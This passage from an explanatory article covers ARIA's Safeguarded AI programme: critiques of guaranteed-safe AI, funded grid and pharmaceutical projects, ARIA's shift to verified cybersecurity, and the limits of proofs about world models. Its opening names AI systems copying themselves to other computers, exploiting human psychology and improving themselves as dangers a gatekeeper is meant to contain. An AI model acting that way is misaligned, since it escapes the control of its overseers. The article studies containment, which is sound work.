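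According to the same post, the AI systems that GS AI is meant to contain may be able to exploit human psychology, copy themselves to other computers or improve themselves. Those dangers come from the AI's general capabilities, so a guarantee would protect people only if operators confined the AI to tasks that a verifier can check. Hatfield-Dodds's charge holds for any claim that GS AI would make it safe to use such an AI more freely.

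He also called GS AI "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair, since the 2024 paper was less than a year old and ARIA was funding many projects that should test it.

### ARIA's physical applications

ARIA has backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set out the original plan to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through a gatekeeper. ARIA's call for applications named energy, transport, telecommunications and healthcare among the possible fields.

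Part of the money went to mathematics. The team list on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* site names 22 theory projects, including one led by Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism. They aim to design languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models that soundly overapproximate many kinds of system. People would still need separate evidence that a model written in such a language is sound.

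One early application concerned Britain's electricity grid, which will soon include millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. Software that adjusts when they draw power could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, AI agents that learn by trial and error could coordinate these devices, but industry won't adopt them without safety guarantees. The team planned to build test problems and a training platform, then connect the platform to ARIA's gatekeeper.

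The project ran from February 2025 to May 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page. PSAL Oxford lists two main results from 2026: a method for coordinating large numbers of devices under uncertainty and network limits, and a demonstration that data centres could help steady the grid by quickly adjusting how much power their chips use. It doesn't claim a formal guarantee for either, so the results show progress on control but don't test whether a verified world model holds.

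Another team, the start-up HASH, worked on the supply of medicines. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and chose the most promising uses for AI. HASH is now building and testing these with industrial partners. ARIA also invited proposals on clinical trials and still lists trial design as a possible demonstration area.

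### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA first cancelled the programme's machine-learning project, which would have given one non-profit £18 million to develop the AI methods that the gatekeeper needed. In the November 2025 interview published by ARIA, Dalrymple said every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the methods would soon arrive without ARIA's help, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the money to its mathematical tools.

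In 2026, ARIA also dropped its planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment. It let first-round projects finish and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. ARIA again attributed the decision to how quickly AI has advanced. The projects were supposed to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than an open chat service, on the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA has concluded that this assumption was false.

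Ammann adds the political reason that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient to AI that isn't behind a gatekeeper.

None of these reasons is about whether anyone can model a grid or a supply chain accurately enough, so the change isn't an admission that the world models failed. But the cancelled call would have funded some of the demonstrations that Hatfield-Dodds asked for, and the question will now stay open longer.

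The new focus on cybersecurity takes the programme towards more closed systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals through dedicated wires and now often use the internet, where attackers can reach them. The proof would cover which messages get through, so the firewall could protect a power grid without a model of electricity demand. Dalrymple notes that feedback comes much faster in information technology, which matters if there is little time to prepare for powerful AI.

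### What ARIA still hopes to model

Ammann's plan remains ambitious about what its tools might eventually cover. A table in an appendix lists example domains in seven groups, with concurrent and distributed systems under software. Its last column gives a main assumption that a useful proof would need in each case.

| Group | Examples from the plan | What a proof would have to assume |
|---|---|---|
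| Software | Operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic protocols | Processors and memory work as specified |
| Hardware | Processor designs, firmware | The finished chip matches the design, and no physical effect outside the model matters |
| Control of machines | Medical devices, water treatment, robots near people | Disturbances and people's movements stay within stated limits |
| Operational decisions | Running an energy system, managing airspace, vaccine supply | Demand, weather and human behaviour stay within stated limits |
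| Science and public policy | Epidemics, climate and weather, clinical trials | The model includes every cause that matters |
| Combining data | Health records, scientific databases | The original records are correct |

The assumptions in the first five rows generally get harder to check from top to bottom. A manufacturer can test a chip against its design, but nobody can rerun an epidemic to check whether a model left out a cause.

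For scientific modelling, Ammann's plan aims for models that people can more easily audit and combine, "not certified autonomy". This lesser goal avoids the apparent conflict between listing climate and weather, which are chaotic, and her earlier remark about suitable domains. She writes that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness for climate, epidemics and the economy.

A consistency proof shows that the parts of a model don't contradict each other. For example, it could show that the heat leaving a simulated ocean always equals the heat entering the simulated air above it. This would catch mistakes, especially when different teams have written the parts. But a consistent model can still be wrong about how fast the real ocean warms, so the proof would not be a safety guarantee in the sense of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

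The plan does aim for guarantees in physical control. It suggests that even if nobody can write out a proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, an AI could be trained to find a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, which is hard to discover but much easier to check.

The plan also suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. These would suit an AI that operates a dam, because doing nothing can cause a flood. But the world model would then have to be sound about what would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe directly.

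The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether ARIA will hold another call for applications that year. For now, ARIA is looking for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. On a later version of its *Safeguarded AI* site, ARIA asks teams to state their assumptions and the attacks they are defending against. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each finished system. That team can look for flaws in the assumptions as well as the code, much as the HACMS attackers could. ARIA had not announced the winners of the first round by early December 2026.
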